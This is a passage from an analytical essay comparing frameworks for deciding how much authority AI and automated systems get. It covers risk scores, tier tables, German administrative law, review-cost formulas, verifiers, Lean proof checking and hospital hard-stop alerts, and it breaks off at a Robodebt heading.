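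Both exemptions save work, but they rest partly on the assumption that simple tasks have low stakes. Software that flags duplicate applications performs a narrow procedural task, yet someone could lose a benefit if the software makes a false match and officials close the flagged file unread. Robodebt's central step, averaging a person's annual income over fortnights, was also simple. An organisation should rate the stakes of simple tasks too, even if the rating takes only a few minutes.

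### What adding points hides

*Criticality-Based Guard Rail Validation for AI Agent Decisions in Autonomous Telecom Networks* (Sharma, 2026) suggests scoring each action that an AI agent proposes to take on a mobile network, using a weighted sum of six factors, S = Σ wᵢdᵢ.

| Factor | Lowest value | Highest value | Weight | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One network element (1) | Whole network (4) | 1 | 4 |
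| Type of action | Read data (0) | Shut down (4) | 1 | 4 |
| Service affected | Connected sensors and machines (1) | Emergency services (4) | 1.5 | 6 |
| Agent's autonomy | Advisory (0) | Autonomous (2) | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | Immediate (0) | Irreversible (2) | 1 | 2 |
| Recent pattern | Normal (0) | Contradictory or bunched actions (2) | 1.5 | 3 |

The maximum score is 21. An action that scores below 5 (low) goes ahead and is logged. From 5 (medium), software checks the action against set limits. From 9 (high), one independent validator, usually another program, must approve it. From 13 (critical), two of three validators must approve it, or all three if it affects emergency services.

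In Sharma's example, an agent wants to save energy by switching off an idle cell, which happens to provide the only emergency coverage in its area. The score is

1 + 3 + (1.5 × 4) + 2 + 1 + 0 = 13

which only just reaches the critical level. One validator agrees, because the cell has no traffic, but the other two object and the system blocks the action. If the operator had been running the agent in supervised mode, the score would have been 12 and a single validator would have decided. With the validator that looked only at traffic, the area would have lost its emergency coverage.

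Because the factor scores are added together, a low score on one can offset a high score on another. Reversibility contributes at most 2 of the 21 points. Suppose a supervised agent is about to shut down one ordinary broadband cell irreversibly, and an autonomous agent is about to switch on a network-wide broadband feature that operators can immediately switch off. Both actions score 11 and get the same check.

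Canada's score has a similar weakness, because the answers about impact can never be enough on their own to require a human decision. Of the 169 risk points, 52 come from the questions about impact and 55 from those about data. A system with the worst possible answers on impact and no points elsewhere would score 31%, which is Level II, so it could decide without a person. Few real systems would have this profile, since harmful decisions usually involve personal data, which adds points.

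Two other rules lower the Canadian score. Departments that don't know an answer must choose the option with the fewest points. A department that earns at least 80% of the separate mitigation points takes 15% off its risk score. A project with 95 risk points (56%, Level III) would fall to about 81 (48%, Level II) and no longer need a human final decision. Departments earn some of the mitigation points for consultation and audit trails, which may be worth having but do not make a wrong decision easier to reverse.

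The simplest remedy is a floor that puts any action that could cause irreversible harm to a person at the top level, whatever its total. Sharma already has a fixed rule for harmless actions, which puts anything that only reads data at the low level. An organisation should limit floors to a few kinds of harm, because most systems do badly on at least one factor and would otherwise end up at the top level.

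Sharma has not tested the scheme on a live network, and warns that small changes in the weights can move actions between levels. He recommends running it in logging-only mode first. When the network has to act too fast to consult validators, the scheme only checks the action against set limits beforehand and looks for bad patterns afterwards.

### Systems that may approve but not refuse

A decision can be wrong in two ways, and one error often does more harm than the other. In the Canadian questionnaire, departments give a single rating for the impact of people being "wrongfully included or overlooked", although these errors may affect different people and differ greatly in severity. If an organisation rates the two errors separately, it can let a system give one answer on its own and leave the other to a person.

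In California, Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make those decisions. The ban does not cover approvals, so insurers can still let software approve a request at once.

It makes sense to treat wrong approvals and wrong refusals differently. If software wrongly approves a treatment, the insurer usually loses money, and the patient gets care that their own doctor recommended. If it wrongly refuses one, the patient may go without care they need and may be too sick to appeal.

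Canada's system for sorting visitor visa applications has a similar design. According to *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), the government rated it Level II, and it can automatically find an applicant eligible. Officers do not see its rules or analysis, which is meant to protect their own judgement. In an approve-only system, officers who know that software has approved the easy cases may view every remaining applicant with suspicion. Hiding the analysis helps, but officers may still guess why a file has reached them. The remaining applicants may also wait longer, so the organisation should measure delays as well as refusals.

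In other settings the reverse is safer. A bank might let software hold a suspicious payment but not release it, because staff can release a held payment an hour later but may never recover one that has gone to a fraudster.

### When human review is worth its cost

The European Data Protection Supervisor, in a checklist on human intervention, EDPS (2026), advises that oversight should be proportionate to risk, with lighter arrangements for lower-risk processing. A break-even calculation gives a rough idea of how large a loss justifies reviewing every output. Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a reviewer catches and corrects, *L* the loss from an uncaught error, and *k* the cost of one review. Review pays when

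c × e × L > k

If 1% of outputs are wrong, reviewers catch 60% of the errors and each review costs 5, review pays for itself only when the average loss from an error exceeds 5 ÷ (0.6 × 0.01), or about 833. On these figures, a clinic would not review automated appointment reminders if a wrong one costs 100, but it would review drug orders if a wrong one costs 10,000.

This calculation assumes that reviewers never spoil a correct output. Let *s* be the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change, and suppose that each such mistake costs as much as an uncaught error. The condition becomes

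c × e × L > k + s × (1 − e) × L

If reviewers spoil just 0.5% of correct outputs, the break-even loss rises from 833 to about 4,760. Above roughly 0.6%, review does more harm than good however large the loss, because reviewers see 99 correct outputs for every error. An organisation that counts only the errors its reviewers catch will miss this harm.

An average loss can also mislead. Suppose that 1% of cases contain an error and each review costs 5. Of every 100 errors, 99 cost 100 each and one costs 100,000. The average loss is 1,099 per error, so review appears worthwhile. But if reviewers catch 60% of the small errors and only 10% of the large ones, each review saves about 1.6 on average, less than it costs. The organisation would do better to find a check aimed at the large errors.

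The formula treats errors as unrelated, so it undervalues review when errors share a cause. A pharmacist who notices one wrong dose may trace it to a faulty table and prevent hundreds more. The formula also puts a price on every harm. Money can make up for a late payment but not for a death, so a hospital may reasonably insist on review even when it costs more than the losses it is calculated to prevent.

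The answer also depends on whose losses count. An insurer pays for the review, while the patient bears most of the harm from a wrongful denial. If the insurer counts only its own losses, a wrongful denial may even look like a saving, because the insurer avoids paying for the treatment. California's law requires a professional to make the decision, regardless of whether that is financially worthwhile for the insurer.

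## Choosing the level of authority

Once an organisation knows how far a task can be written as a rule and how much harm an error would do, it has to use both to choose a level of authority. Several published rules for making this choice mostly agree on the easy cases. They differ on how much authority to give an AI system when a program can check the work completely but an error could kill someone, and on whether the system should even advise on dangerous questions that no program can check.

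### Combining checkability with stakes

*HAIF* has the most detailed table. A team rates each task on structuredness (how well defined the inputs, constraints and expected output are), verifiability (how feasible it is to check the output), the consequence of an error, and the AI system's demonstrated capability on that type of task. The consequence is low if the error stays inside the organisation and someone can correct it, medium if it reaches outsiders at moderate cost, and high if it causes legal, financial, safety or reputational harm.

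| Structuredness | Verifiability | Demonstrated capability | Low consequence | Medium consequence | High consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Mature | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| High | High | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| High | Medium | Established | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Established | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Medium | Medium | Emerging | Tier 2 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
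| Low on either one | Low on either one | Any | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |
| Any | Any | Unproven | Tier 1 (pilot) | Tier 1 (pilot) | AI-restricted |

At Tier 1 a person does the work with some help from AI. At Tier 2 the AI produces the output and a person reviews all of it before delivery. At Tier 3 the output goes out, automated checks run, and people review a sample afterwards, starting at 20% if the team has no error history. At Tier 4 the system works independently within set limits, and people handle exceptions and audit it periodically. "AI-restricted" means the team forbids AI on the task. The AI therefore informs or advises at Tiers 1 and 2, while at Tiers 3 and 4 its output stands unless someone intervenes. At every tier, each output has a named human owner.

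Seven of the 36 possible combinations of structuredness, verifiability and capability have no row in the table. One of them, a well-defined, easily checked task on which the system's capability is still emerging, must be common. The table also gives new systems no way to qualify for high-consequence tasks. A system counts as unproven on any task it has never done and can advance only through evidence from lower tiers, but the table bans unproven systems from high-consequence tasks, so they can never produce that evidence. A team would have to count results from low-stakes versions of the same task, or from trials in which the output has no effect.

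*Designing Decision Rights for AI* (Sebastian, Weill and colleagues, 2026) uses only two ratings in its AI Decision Matrix, ambiguity and risk. Ambiguity is how clearly the data determine the answer, and risk is how costly and how hard to reverse a wrong decision would be. The matrix is based on thirty interviews with executives and is part of the work of MIT's Center for Information Systems Research (CISR).

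| | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low ambiguity | Routine: automate | Consequential: manage |
| High ambiguity | Exploratory: enable | Strategic: lead |

Their examples come from One New Zealand, a telecoms company that was running more than fifty AI agents in early 2026. A routine decision is choosing customers for a marketing campaign. An agent turns the marketer's request into a database query, and a process owner watches for patterns in the results. A consequential decision is whether an agent may upgrade a customer's plan. People set guardrails, monitor the agent and handle exceptions. The company's leaders decided that it must never get a price wrong, and used that constraint to work out which conversations need a person. For exploratory decisions, such as ideas for campaigns, marketing staff work with the AI and discard what doesn't fit the brand. For strategic decisions,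 such as balancing demand and capacity across the network, the AI analyses and recommends, and people decide.

The matrix is easy to remember, but each rating has only two values, and the ambiguity rating combines two different problems. MIT Sloan's *A framework for determining when AI can make decisions* defines ambiguity as both how clearly the data determine the answer and how far people agree on it. When a bank's software flags a card payment, everyone agrees that the payment is fraudulent if the cardholder did not authorise it, but the data available at that moment do not settle whether the cardholder did. More data or a measured error rate would help with that problem, but would not resolve a disagreement between two psychiatrists about what counts as the better drug.

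### Starting from how the output is accepted

Tan instead starts by looking for a mechanism that could accept or reject the system's output. The procedure is a series of questions in a fixed order, and the first decisive answer determines how much authority the system gets.

| Question | Decisive answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does an established deterministic tool already do the job, with no justified gain from AI? | Yes | Type D: keep the tool |
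| Can AI contribute something useful, and is it allowed to? | No | Type E: no AI |
| May something the AI produced become the final output? | No | Type C (assist): AI advises, an authorised person produces the output |
| Is there an approved formalisation and a sound verifier for it? | Yes | Type A: the verifier admits or rejects each output |
| Is there an approved formalisation and a gate calibrated on a sample of cases? | Yes | Type B: the statistical gate admits or rejects each output |
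| None of the above | – | Type C (adjudicate): AI drafts, an authorised person accepts or rejects |

The organisation then checks whether it has the evidence to operate the arrangement. A hospital might classify discharge letters as Type C (adjudicate) and find that it has not yet authorised anyone to accept them. It would keep the classification, mark the unit "not ready" and continue writing the letters without AI.

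Tan is unusual in asking whether AI is needed at all. If a verifier would only repeat the calculation the AI was supposed to do, the AI adds nothing, so the unit is Type D and ordinary software should do it. But none of the questions covers the stakes of an error. An organisation can consider the stakes only when it judges whether to let AI produce the final output. If it doesn't rate them then, it could give a verifier the final decision on a matter of life and death without ever having discussed what an error would mean.

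Li and colleagues include the stakes in their ratings. They grade a task on how fully its outputs can be verified, how long and irreversible the chain of actions is, how contested the goal is, and how much formal accountability the decision carries. They use these grades to sort tasks into five tiers.

| Tier | Typical tasks | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mechanically verifiable | Proof checking, reconciling settlements | Review the specification and the verifier in advance |
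| 2. Statistically auditable | Classification, risk pre-screening | Audit samples and monitor continuously |
| 3. Long-chain, open-ended | Long-running agents, autonomous driving | Check at intervals and before irreversible actions; handle exceptions |
| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, product definition | Set and revise the goal, with AI as analyst and adviser |
| 5. Accountability-terminal | Medical sign-off, court decisions | Sign the final decision where the rules require an answerable person |

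These tiers are kinds of oversight rather than ranked levels, so several can apply to one task. For instance, if the law requires someone to approve software that a coding agent wrote, the software needs that person's signature as well as the compiler check and the sampled tests.

For long tasks, Li and colleagues calculate how many steps an agent may take between checks. If each step is correct with probability at least *p*, given that the earlier ones were, then *L* steps in a row are all correct with probability at least *p*ᴸ. To keep this at or above a target τ, the longest permissible run is

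L* = ⌊ln τ / ln p⌋

In their illustrative example, the agent has a 95% chance of getting each step right (p = 0.95) and the run must have at least a 50% chance of being error-free (τ = 0.5), so the agent may take up to 13 steps. A 50% chance is a low target for serious work, though. Raising τ to 0.9 cuts the limit to 2 steps, or to 10 for an agent with p = 0.99. An agent's authority can therefore grow with its reliability even if the list of actions it may take stays the same.

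The clinical scale that Liu and Liu propose is more useful for describing levels of authority than for choosing between them. Software at A0 supplies information, and at A1 it gives advice. At A2 it prepares a finished order, which a clinician must authorise for that patient. At A3 it acts within set bounds without authorisation in each case, and at A4 it manages care and adapts as it goes. A1 and A2 are both advisory, because nothing happens until a clinician agrees. But at A1 the doctor still has to write the order, while at A2 a click may be enough, which makes careless approval easier. Giving finished orders a separate level is therefore an improvement on scales that treat all advice alike.

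Liu and Liu propose that a hospital write two documents to justify the level it chooses. One records what the software may do and under what conditions, much like a clinician's scope of practice. The other is a safety case linking that authority to evidence from the hospital's own deployment and to the remaining risks. Liu and Liu treat greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital with good evidence may still stay at A1 or A2.

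### Discretion in German law

Since 2017, Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed a public authority to issue an administrative act (a binding decision, such as a permit or a fee notice) entirely by automatic means only if a legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appreciation (Lexmea, *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*).

An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose between several lawful outcomes. According to the German Federal Bar (BRAK, 2026), the official chooses by weighing public interests against those of the individuals affected, so there is a basic tension between discretion and automation. A margin of appreciation is leeway in judging whether a statutory condition applies, as when examiners grade an oral exam. Courts review such judgements only to a limited extent.

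Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, trace four purposes of section 35a to the parliamentary report on the amendment. The section confirms that fully automated acts exist in law, limits them to cases without discretion, lets the legislature rather than the agencies decide which procedures are suitable, and protects the legislature's freedom to make that choice. On one reading, lawmakers wanted to allow full automation only in cases that computers can easily handle and courts can fully review. The section restricts only full automation, and an agency that uses software to advise its officials faces few legal barriers.

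Scholars have criticised the test from both sides. Some vague legal terms, such as "prevailing public interest", give officials no legal discretion, because a court can review the answer in full. But deciding what the public interest requires takes judgement, so section 35a can permit the automation of decisions that no program could make. Some scholars read the section as excluding these cases too, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer find no basis for that reading in its legislative history.

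The test can also be too strict. An official may have discretion on paper when the facts leave only one lawful choice. Scholars call this discretion reduced to zero, and think automation may be lawful in such cases. It is less clear whether automation is lawful when an agency adopts internal guidelines that fix how it will use its discretion. In both situations the law grants a choice that the official no longer has in practice, so legal discretion is at best a rough guide to whether a task is formalisable.

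The parallel rules for tax and social benefits are looser, allowing full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the individual case. In tax assessment, an official handles a case if risk-management software flags it, staff pick it at random, or the taxpayer asks for this on the return. I think this design is better for mass decisions, because unusual cases can go to an official while the rest stay automated. But it depends on the software flagging those cases or on taxpayers knowing to ask.

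Bavaria went further in 2022 and dropped the restrictions in section 35a from its own law. Its agencies must instead check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness, and offer people non-digital advice and hearings. The federal government may also widen the use of automation. Its modernisation agenda includes a legal basis for fully automated acts, according to Bitkom, the German digital industry association.

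So far agencies have made little use of section 35a. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer name broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registration as the few practical examples. If an agency automates a decision without the necessary legal basis, the decision is unlawful but usually not void. If the decision called for discretion, the flaw is more serious and the decision may be void, because the agency failed to exercise a judgement the law required.

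### Five tasks under each rule

The differences are easier to see when every rule has to deal with the same tasks:

- Invoice arithmetic: software checks that the lines of an incoming invoice add up to its total. Mistakes are cheap to correct.
- Dose limit: software blocks any dose above an absolute maximum. An error could kill.
- Fraud flag: software holds a card payment that the cardholder may not have authorised. Staff can release it within the hour, and the truth usually emerges later.
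- Treatment: someone has to choose between surgery and drugs for a seriously ill patient, and competent doctors may differ.
- Design concept: someone has to choose between an arch and a suspension design for a footbridge. Later analysis would expose a dangerous choice, but only after months of wasted work.

Suppose the AI system's capability is mature for the arithmetic and the dose limit, and established for the fraud flag. The last row treats each task as if a German authority were issuing an administrative act.

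| Rule | Invoice arithmetic | Dose limit | Fraud flag | Treatment | Design concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *HAIF* | Tier 4 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | AI-restricted | Tier 1 |
| AI Decision Matrix | Automate | Manage | Manage or enable | Lead | Enable or lead |
| Tan | D | D | B if calibrated, otherwise C (adjudicate) | C (assist) | C (assist) |
| Li and colleagues | Tier 1 | Tier 1, plus Tier 5 if the rules require a signature | Tier 2 | Tier 5 | Tier 4 |
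| Liu and Liu | Not clinical | A3 | Not clinical | A1, or A2 if the software prepares the order | Not clinical |
| Section 35a | Allowed if a law permits it | Allowed if a law permits it | Barred if officials have discretion over holds | Barred | Barred |

Invoice arithmetic is an easy case, although Tan would point out that a spreadsheet can do it without AI. The same is true of checking the dose limit, which only requires comparing two numbers.

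*HAIF* gives an odd result when applied to the dose limit, because its tiers suit systems that produce work. Under Tier 2, a person would review each decision to block an order before it took effect. The limit would then offer no protection unless the order was held during the review, which would turn an absolute limit into a gate.

The fraud flag has no obvious place in the AI Decision Matrix, for the reason already given. Tan deals with it more easily, as do Li and colleagues, because both allow for errors that people can't detect in a single case but can count across many. The design concept is also hard to place in the matrix, because its stakes are moderate and the matrix offers only low and high.

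### High-stakes work that a program can check

The main disagreement concerns AI output that is hard to produce and easy to check. The dose limit is too simple to illustrate it, but radiotherapy planning may be an example. An AI system designs a plan by choosing the angles and strengths of the beams. A separate program calculates the dose that would reach the tumour and each nearby organ, and rejects any plan outside the approved limits. Suppose the hospital has good evidence that this program never accepts a plan that breaks the limits.

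*HAIF* would still require a person to review every plan in full, because it caps high-consequence work at Tier 2. Tan's procedure would let a plan that passes the automated check go ahead if the hospital permits delegation, and a person would decide only what the limits do not cover. Li and colleagues would keep the automated check and add a signature if the governing rules require an answerable person. The AI Decision Matrix is closest to Tan's procedure, since "manage" means guardrails, monitoring and human handling of exceptions.

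The fidelity gap is the best argument for reviewing everything. If someone has outlined the tumour in the wrong place on the scan, a plan can satisfy every limit and still miss the cancer. A physicist who reads the whole plan may notice. *HAIF* also assumes that checking work is generally easier than producing it, so a reviewer need not be as good a planner as the AI. However, review takes 30% to 60% of the effort on a Tier 2 task, according to the framework's planning figures. For work that no available person can verify, *HAIF* recommends automated testing and formal verification over "performative human review". That advice is hard to reconcile with a cap that stays in place however thoroughly the work is verified.

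Tan argues that a sound verifier protects against plans that break the approved limits, however unreliable the AI is. A reviewer who rechecks those limits adds nothing. Anything outside them should go to a named person as a separate decision, which is more likely to get proper attention than a vague instruction to check everything. The weakness is review narrowing, where reviewers check only what is listed, because people are likely to forget to list problems such as a misplaced outline.

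Li and colleagues want the signature for a different reason, which is that a person, unlike a verifier, can answer to a patient or a court. They add that the signature means little unless the signer has the evidence, the time and the power to refuse. On this point they are closer to Tan than they first appear, because a hospital following Tan could treat the signature as a separate decision that an authorised person makes after the check.

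How much a full review adds depends on γ, here the share of accepted plans that meet the limits but are still wrong for the patient. With γ as the error rate, and leaving aside the cost of the review itself, the break-even condition for human review becomes

c × γ > s × (1 − γ)

Suppose reviewers catch half of the bad plans (c = 0.5) and spoil 0.5% of the good ones (s = 0.005). Review then helps if the share of plans that are bad (γ) is above about 1%. At 3%, review prevents roughly three times as much harm as it causes, but at 0.1% it causes ten times as much as it prevents. In radiotherapy a spoiled plan may often mean only a delay, which favours review. If spoiling a good plan does a tenth of the harm of missing a bad one, the break-even γ falls to about 0.1%.

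A hospital that has just installed such a system does not know γ, so it is sensible to start with full review and use the reviewers' findings to estimate it. Once the estimate is low and well supported, I think the hospital should remove the cap, because otherwise it would be paying for a review that may be making care worse.

### Advice on high-stakes judgement

The rules also disagree on whether AI should have any role in high-consequence tasks that are poorly defined or hard to verify. *HAIF* bars AI from these tasks altogether, and gives security audits and legal review as examples of work that may need unaided human judgement. The AI Decision Matrix, Tan, Li and colleagues and Liu and Liu all let AI advise on such tasks.

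A ban would mean giving up systems like the one at ExxonMobil that *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes. This system is an AI copilot for engineers who run oil and gas wells. They have to review about 20,000 field reports a year, including free-text job logs, inspection records and drawings. The copilot searches the reports and databases, reads drawings, extracts signs of equipment failure and runs physics-based calculations to size equipment. Conventional software checks its reasoning at each step.

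The company rates an agent's capability and its authority on separate five-level scales. Reviewers assess capability first, which sets an upper limit on authority. If the risk is unacceptable at that level, they lower the authority until it is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the team has to redesign the system. The copilot can plan and call tools well enough for the third level, where agents carry out multi-step work under supervision, but ExxonMobil deployed it at the second, where it may only advise.

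Zheng and colleagues give three reasons for limiting the copilot's authority. Nobody can verify its conclusions against an independent record of what is true. Actions in the field are mostly irreversible; for example, installing equipment of the wrong size down a well cannot be undone. And reading the evidence correctly often takes tacit knowledge that only experienced engineers have. All three reasons concern the work, not the AI, so a more capable model would not by itself justify more authority. Better verification might, and the company expects that some narrow, reversible parts of the work could move to a higher level of authority as its checks improve.

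The same company gave more authority to an agent that finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The agent's results can be compared with the source data and its repairs can be reversed, so the company lets it act under supervision. The agent is technically capable of working at the next level, without supervision, but the company does not allow this because an unsupervised repair could corrupt the systems that depend on the data.

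On the *HAIF* table, the oil-field copilot would probably be AI-restricted, because its conclusions are hard to verify and errors can endanger people. A ban would remove the temptation to trust a fluent summary, but it would also leave engineers to find the few reports that matter among 20,000 without help, so an advisory role looks like the better choice here. Zheng and colleagues defend that role by arguing that a human reviewer can catch a flawed recommendation, but they have not published figures on how often the engineers do.

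### How far the rules have been tested

No one has shown that any of these rules leads to better decisions than an organisation would make without it. *HAIF* has not been evaluated in the field, and its worked example uses an invented software team. Li and colleagues collected no new data, and their high, medium and low grades are qualitative judgements. Liu and Liu apply their levels to documented systems and hypothetical scenarios, and say that this does not show that delegated action is safe.

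People have at least applied the other rules to real work. Sebastian and colleagues describe what executives say their companies do, which is useful evidence that people can apply the matrix but not that the companies chose well. Tan ran the procedure on one engineering workflow and makes no claim about safety or productivity. ExxonMobil has deployed two systems, and Zheng and colleagues leave the wider evaluation to future work. Section 35a has the longest record, but it includes too few fully automated procedures for anyone to learn much about errors.

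Two people who separately apply the same rule to the same task should also arrive at the same level of authority. This is a more basic test, and it applies to any written criterion. None of these works reports the result of such a test, although Liu and Liu call for one and Zheng and colleagues plan to study how assignments vary.

The worked example in *HAIF* suggests that agreement may be poor. The invented team rates a script for moving production data as high consequence and the AI's capability as emerging, then puts the script at Tier 1, although the table bars AI with emerging capability from all high-consequence work. The team also puts its user documentation at Tier 2, although the table allows no more than Tier 1 for the ratings the team gave it. The tiers are only defaults, so a team may depart from them, but the example gives no reason for doing so.

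An organisation can run this test itself in an afternoon, with two people and about twenty functions. If the two people choose different levels for a function, they should compare the ratings behind their choices, because they may really disagree about how bad an error would be.

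## Letting a system enforce a rule

When a system enforces a rule, nobody can correct its mistakes in the case at hand. The organisation has to prepare for those mistakes beforehand and put them right afterwards. Before a hospital lets software block every dose above a maximum with no override, four conditions should hold:

- The checking program is a sound verifier, meaning that it never accepts something that breaks the written rule.
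- Its inputs stay within the range for which the hospital approved the rule.
- Every rejected order has a declared route, such as a pharmacist who must find an alternative within the hour.
- The people affected can contest the result, and someone has the power to change both the result and the rule.

Tan's framework requires a verifier, an input range and a route for rejections. The right to contest a rejection comes from administrative law, and it matters most when the system rejects a person's claim or treatment rather than an engineering drawing.

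### What a sound verifier guarantees

Suppose a program V accepts or rejects each output *o* that an AI system produces from an input *i*. The verifier is sound if

V(i, o) = accept ⇒ Ŝ(i, o) = 1

where Ŝ is the approved formalisation. If only accepted outputs can take effect, then every output that takes effect on a valid input satisfies Ŝ. This holds for each output individually, not just on average. If nine out of ten AI-designed radiotherapy plans break the dose limits, the hospital will waste a lot of computing time, but no plan that breaks the limits will reach a patient.

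The guarantee depends on V being sound, which someone may be able to prove mathematically. Otherwise the organisation relies on testing, review and perhaps a second program written by a separate team. Tan records this as engineering evidence rather than proof, because a program that passes every test may still fail on the next case. The verifier also has to finish in the time available.

Even a proven verifier cannot close the fidelity gap. Its guarantee also doesn't hold for inputs outside the declared range, such as the child's weight in pounds.

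Soundness does not prevent wrong rejections either, since a program that rejects everything is sound. Tan treats the rejection of good work as reducing efficiency, not assurance. That is reasonable for a computer-generated drawing, because the AI system can draw it again, but much less so for a prescription, because the patient may need the drug now.

The route for rejected cases, which Tan calls the fallback, matters partly because it determines how much authority the verifier has. Tan gives three examples: the AI system tries again, a person does the work by hand, or a person adjudicates the case. The verifier enforces the rule if any replacement has to pass the same check, but it is only a gate if the adjudicator may release the rejected output unchanged. Declaring a fallback doesn't ensure that it works, so the organisation needs separate evidence that someone will pick up the rejected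 cases and handle them well.

Tan also works out when such an arrangement beats the process it replaces. With a sound verifier,

d_gate − d_M = P(E) × [q_M(E) − γ]

The left side is the difference between the new and old processes in the share of cases that end with an acceptable result. P(E) is the share of cases in which the verifier accepts the AI system's output, and q_M(E) is the old process's error rate on those same cases. As before, γ is the share of accepted outputs that satisfy the formalisation but not the requirement.

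Suppose the verifier accepts 80% of the radiotherapy plans, human planners would have got 2% of those cases wrong, and γ is 0.5%. The gain is 0.8 × (0.02 − 0.005) = 0.012, or 1.2 more acceptable plans per 100 cases. If γ is 3%, the hospital gets 0.8 fewer acceptable plans per 100 cases. The comparison must use the planners' error rate on the accepted cases, which may be much lower than their overall rate if the verifier accepts mostly easy ones.

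The formula also assumes that rejected cases turn out as well as they would have under the old process. This assumption could be wrong if those cases now wait in a queue, or if planners who handle only rejected cases get out of practice.

### A machine-checked proof

Mathematics comes closer than most fields to meeting these conditions. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs, which a small program called the kernel checks. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture on which computer scientists had built many other results, and OpenAI published a Lean proof alongside the paper.

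The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for *n* variables makes a certain kind of logical formula true. Trying every combination takes about 2ⁿ steps. As Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis held that for some constant c > 0 every algorithm needs time 2^(cn). The new algorithm's running time is, apart from a much smaller factor,

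2^(O(n log log n / √log n))

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so for any positive *c*, the exponent eventually falls below *cn*.

Lean checks every step of the proof, so nobody has to trust the model that found it. But the kernel confirms only that the proof establishes the theorem as someone wrote it in Lean. If that person had defined "running time" wrongly, the kernel could have accepted a valid proof of a different theorem. The theorem's statement therefore serves as the approved formalisation, and people have to check that it matches what they meant.

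In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider compared the Lean statement with the one in the paper the day after the announcement. The Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, but its bound is slightly weaker than the paper's. The weaker bound still refutes the hypothesis, but anyone who needs the paper's exact bound has to rely on the written proof.

The main attraction of this arrangement is that checking a statement takes far less work than checking a whole proof. Mathematicians still want to understand the argument. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler follow-up proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later. OpenAI also arranged for three complexity theorists, including both originators of the hypothesis, to verify and study its proof.

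People can also read too much into a correct theorem. Szeider calculated that the version of the algorithm that achieves the paper's bound tries every combination unless the input has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, more than any computer could store. A company that expected the result to make its scheduling software faster soon would be relying on a claim that nobody had proved.

Relying on a checker also requires evidence that the checker is sound. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the software security firm Trail of Bits, presents a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 accepted. The proof exploited a function that extracts part of a text. Lean's logical definition of the function returned nothing when given an extremely distant position, but the compiled version returned the whole text. These two results contradict each other, and a contradiction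 lets one prove anything.

The bogus proof used an option that trusts Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists this reliance on the compiler if the user asks for a proof's assumptions. Lean's developers fixed part of the problem within about three hours and the rest within five days. Recording only that Lean accepted a proof is therefore not enough. An organisation that relies on a verifier should also record its version and which components it had to trust, and run a second, independent checker where one exists.

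### Hard stops in hospitals

Hospital software is a harder case, because wrongly rejecting an order can hurt a patient. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens its effect, so patients who take both can bleed dangerously. Software can detect the combination with certainty if both orders are in the system.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested a near-total block on prescribing two interacting drugs together in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. They randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia to the block or standard practice. They counted a response as desirable if, within ten minutes of the alert, the clinician had not reordered the drug that triggered it.

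| Group | Alerts | Desired response | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-total block | 194 | 111 | 57.2% |
| Standard practice | 148 | 20 | 13.5% |

The block greatly changed prescribing, but the trial ended early because four patients in that group had delays in treatment they needed immediately. Two waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin.

The software correctly flagged the interaction between the two drugs, so a more accurate program would not have prevented these delays. The written rule was "do not combine these drugs", but the real requirement was closer to "do not combine them unless the patient needs both". A gate would have left that exception to the doctor. The patients also needed a faster route to treatment once the software stopped an order.

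The trial cannot establish whether the block did more good than harm. It mainly measured what clinicians ordered rather than how many patients bled. The four delays are enough to show that the harm was real, but too few to give a reliable rate.

Later evidence on hard stops is more favourable. In *Efficacy and Unintended Consequences of Hard-Stop Alerts in Electronic Health Record Systems* (2018), Powers, Shiffman and colleagues reviewed 32 studies. They counted an alert as a hard stop if it prevented an action or allowed it only when a third party overrode the alert, so their results cover strict gates as well as enforcement. Health outcomes improved in 79% of the studies that measured them, and processes, such as whether clinicians ordered the right test, improved in 88% of the studies that measured those. Four studies compared hard stops with soft stops, which clinicians can dismiss and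 often do, and hard stops did better in three.

Only 11 of the 32 studies reported on unintended consequences, which included delays to care, more frequent alerts and staff avoiding the blocked workflow. The high success rates therefore come from studies that mostly measured benefits. Hospitals are also probably more likely to publish results for a hard stop that worked than for one they switched off.

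Before enforcing a rule, a hospital can look for exceptions by running it on last year's orders and asking pharmacists which of the orders it would have blocked were right for the patient. If they find none among 300 such orders for paracetamol, a hard stop looks reasonable. If they find 15, the rule should be a gate until someone can write the exception into it.

### Robodebt

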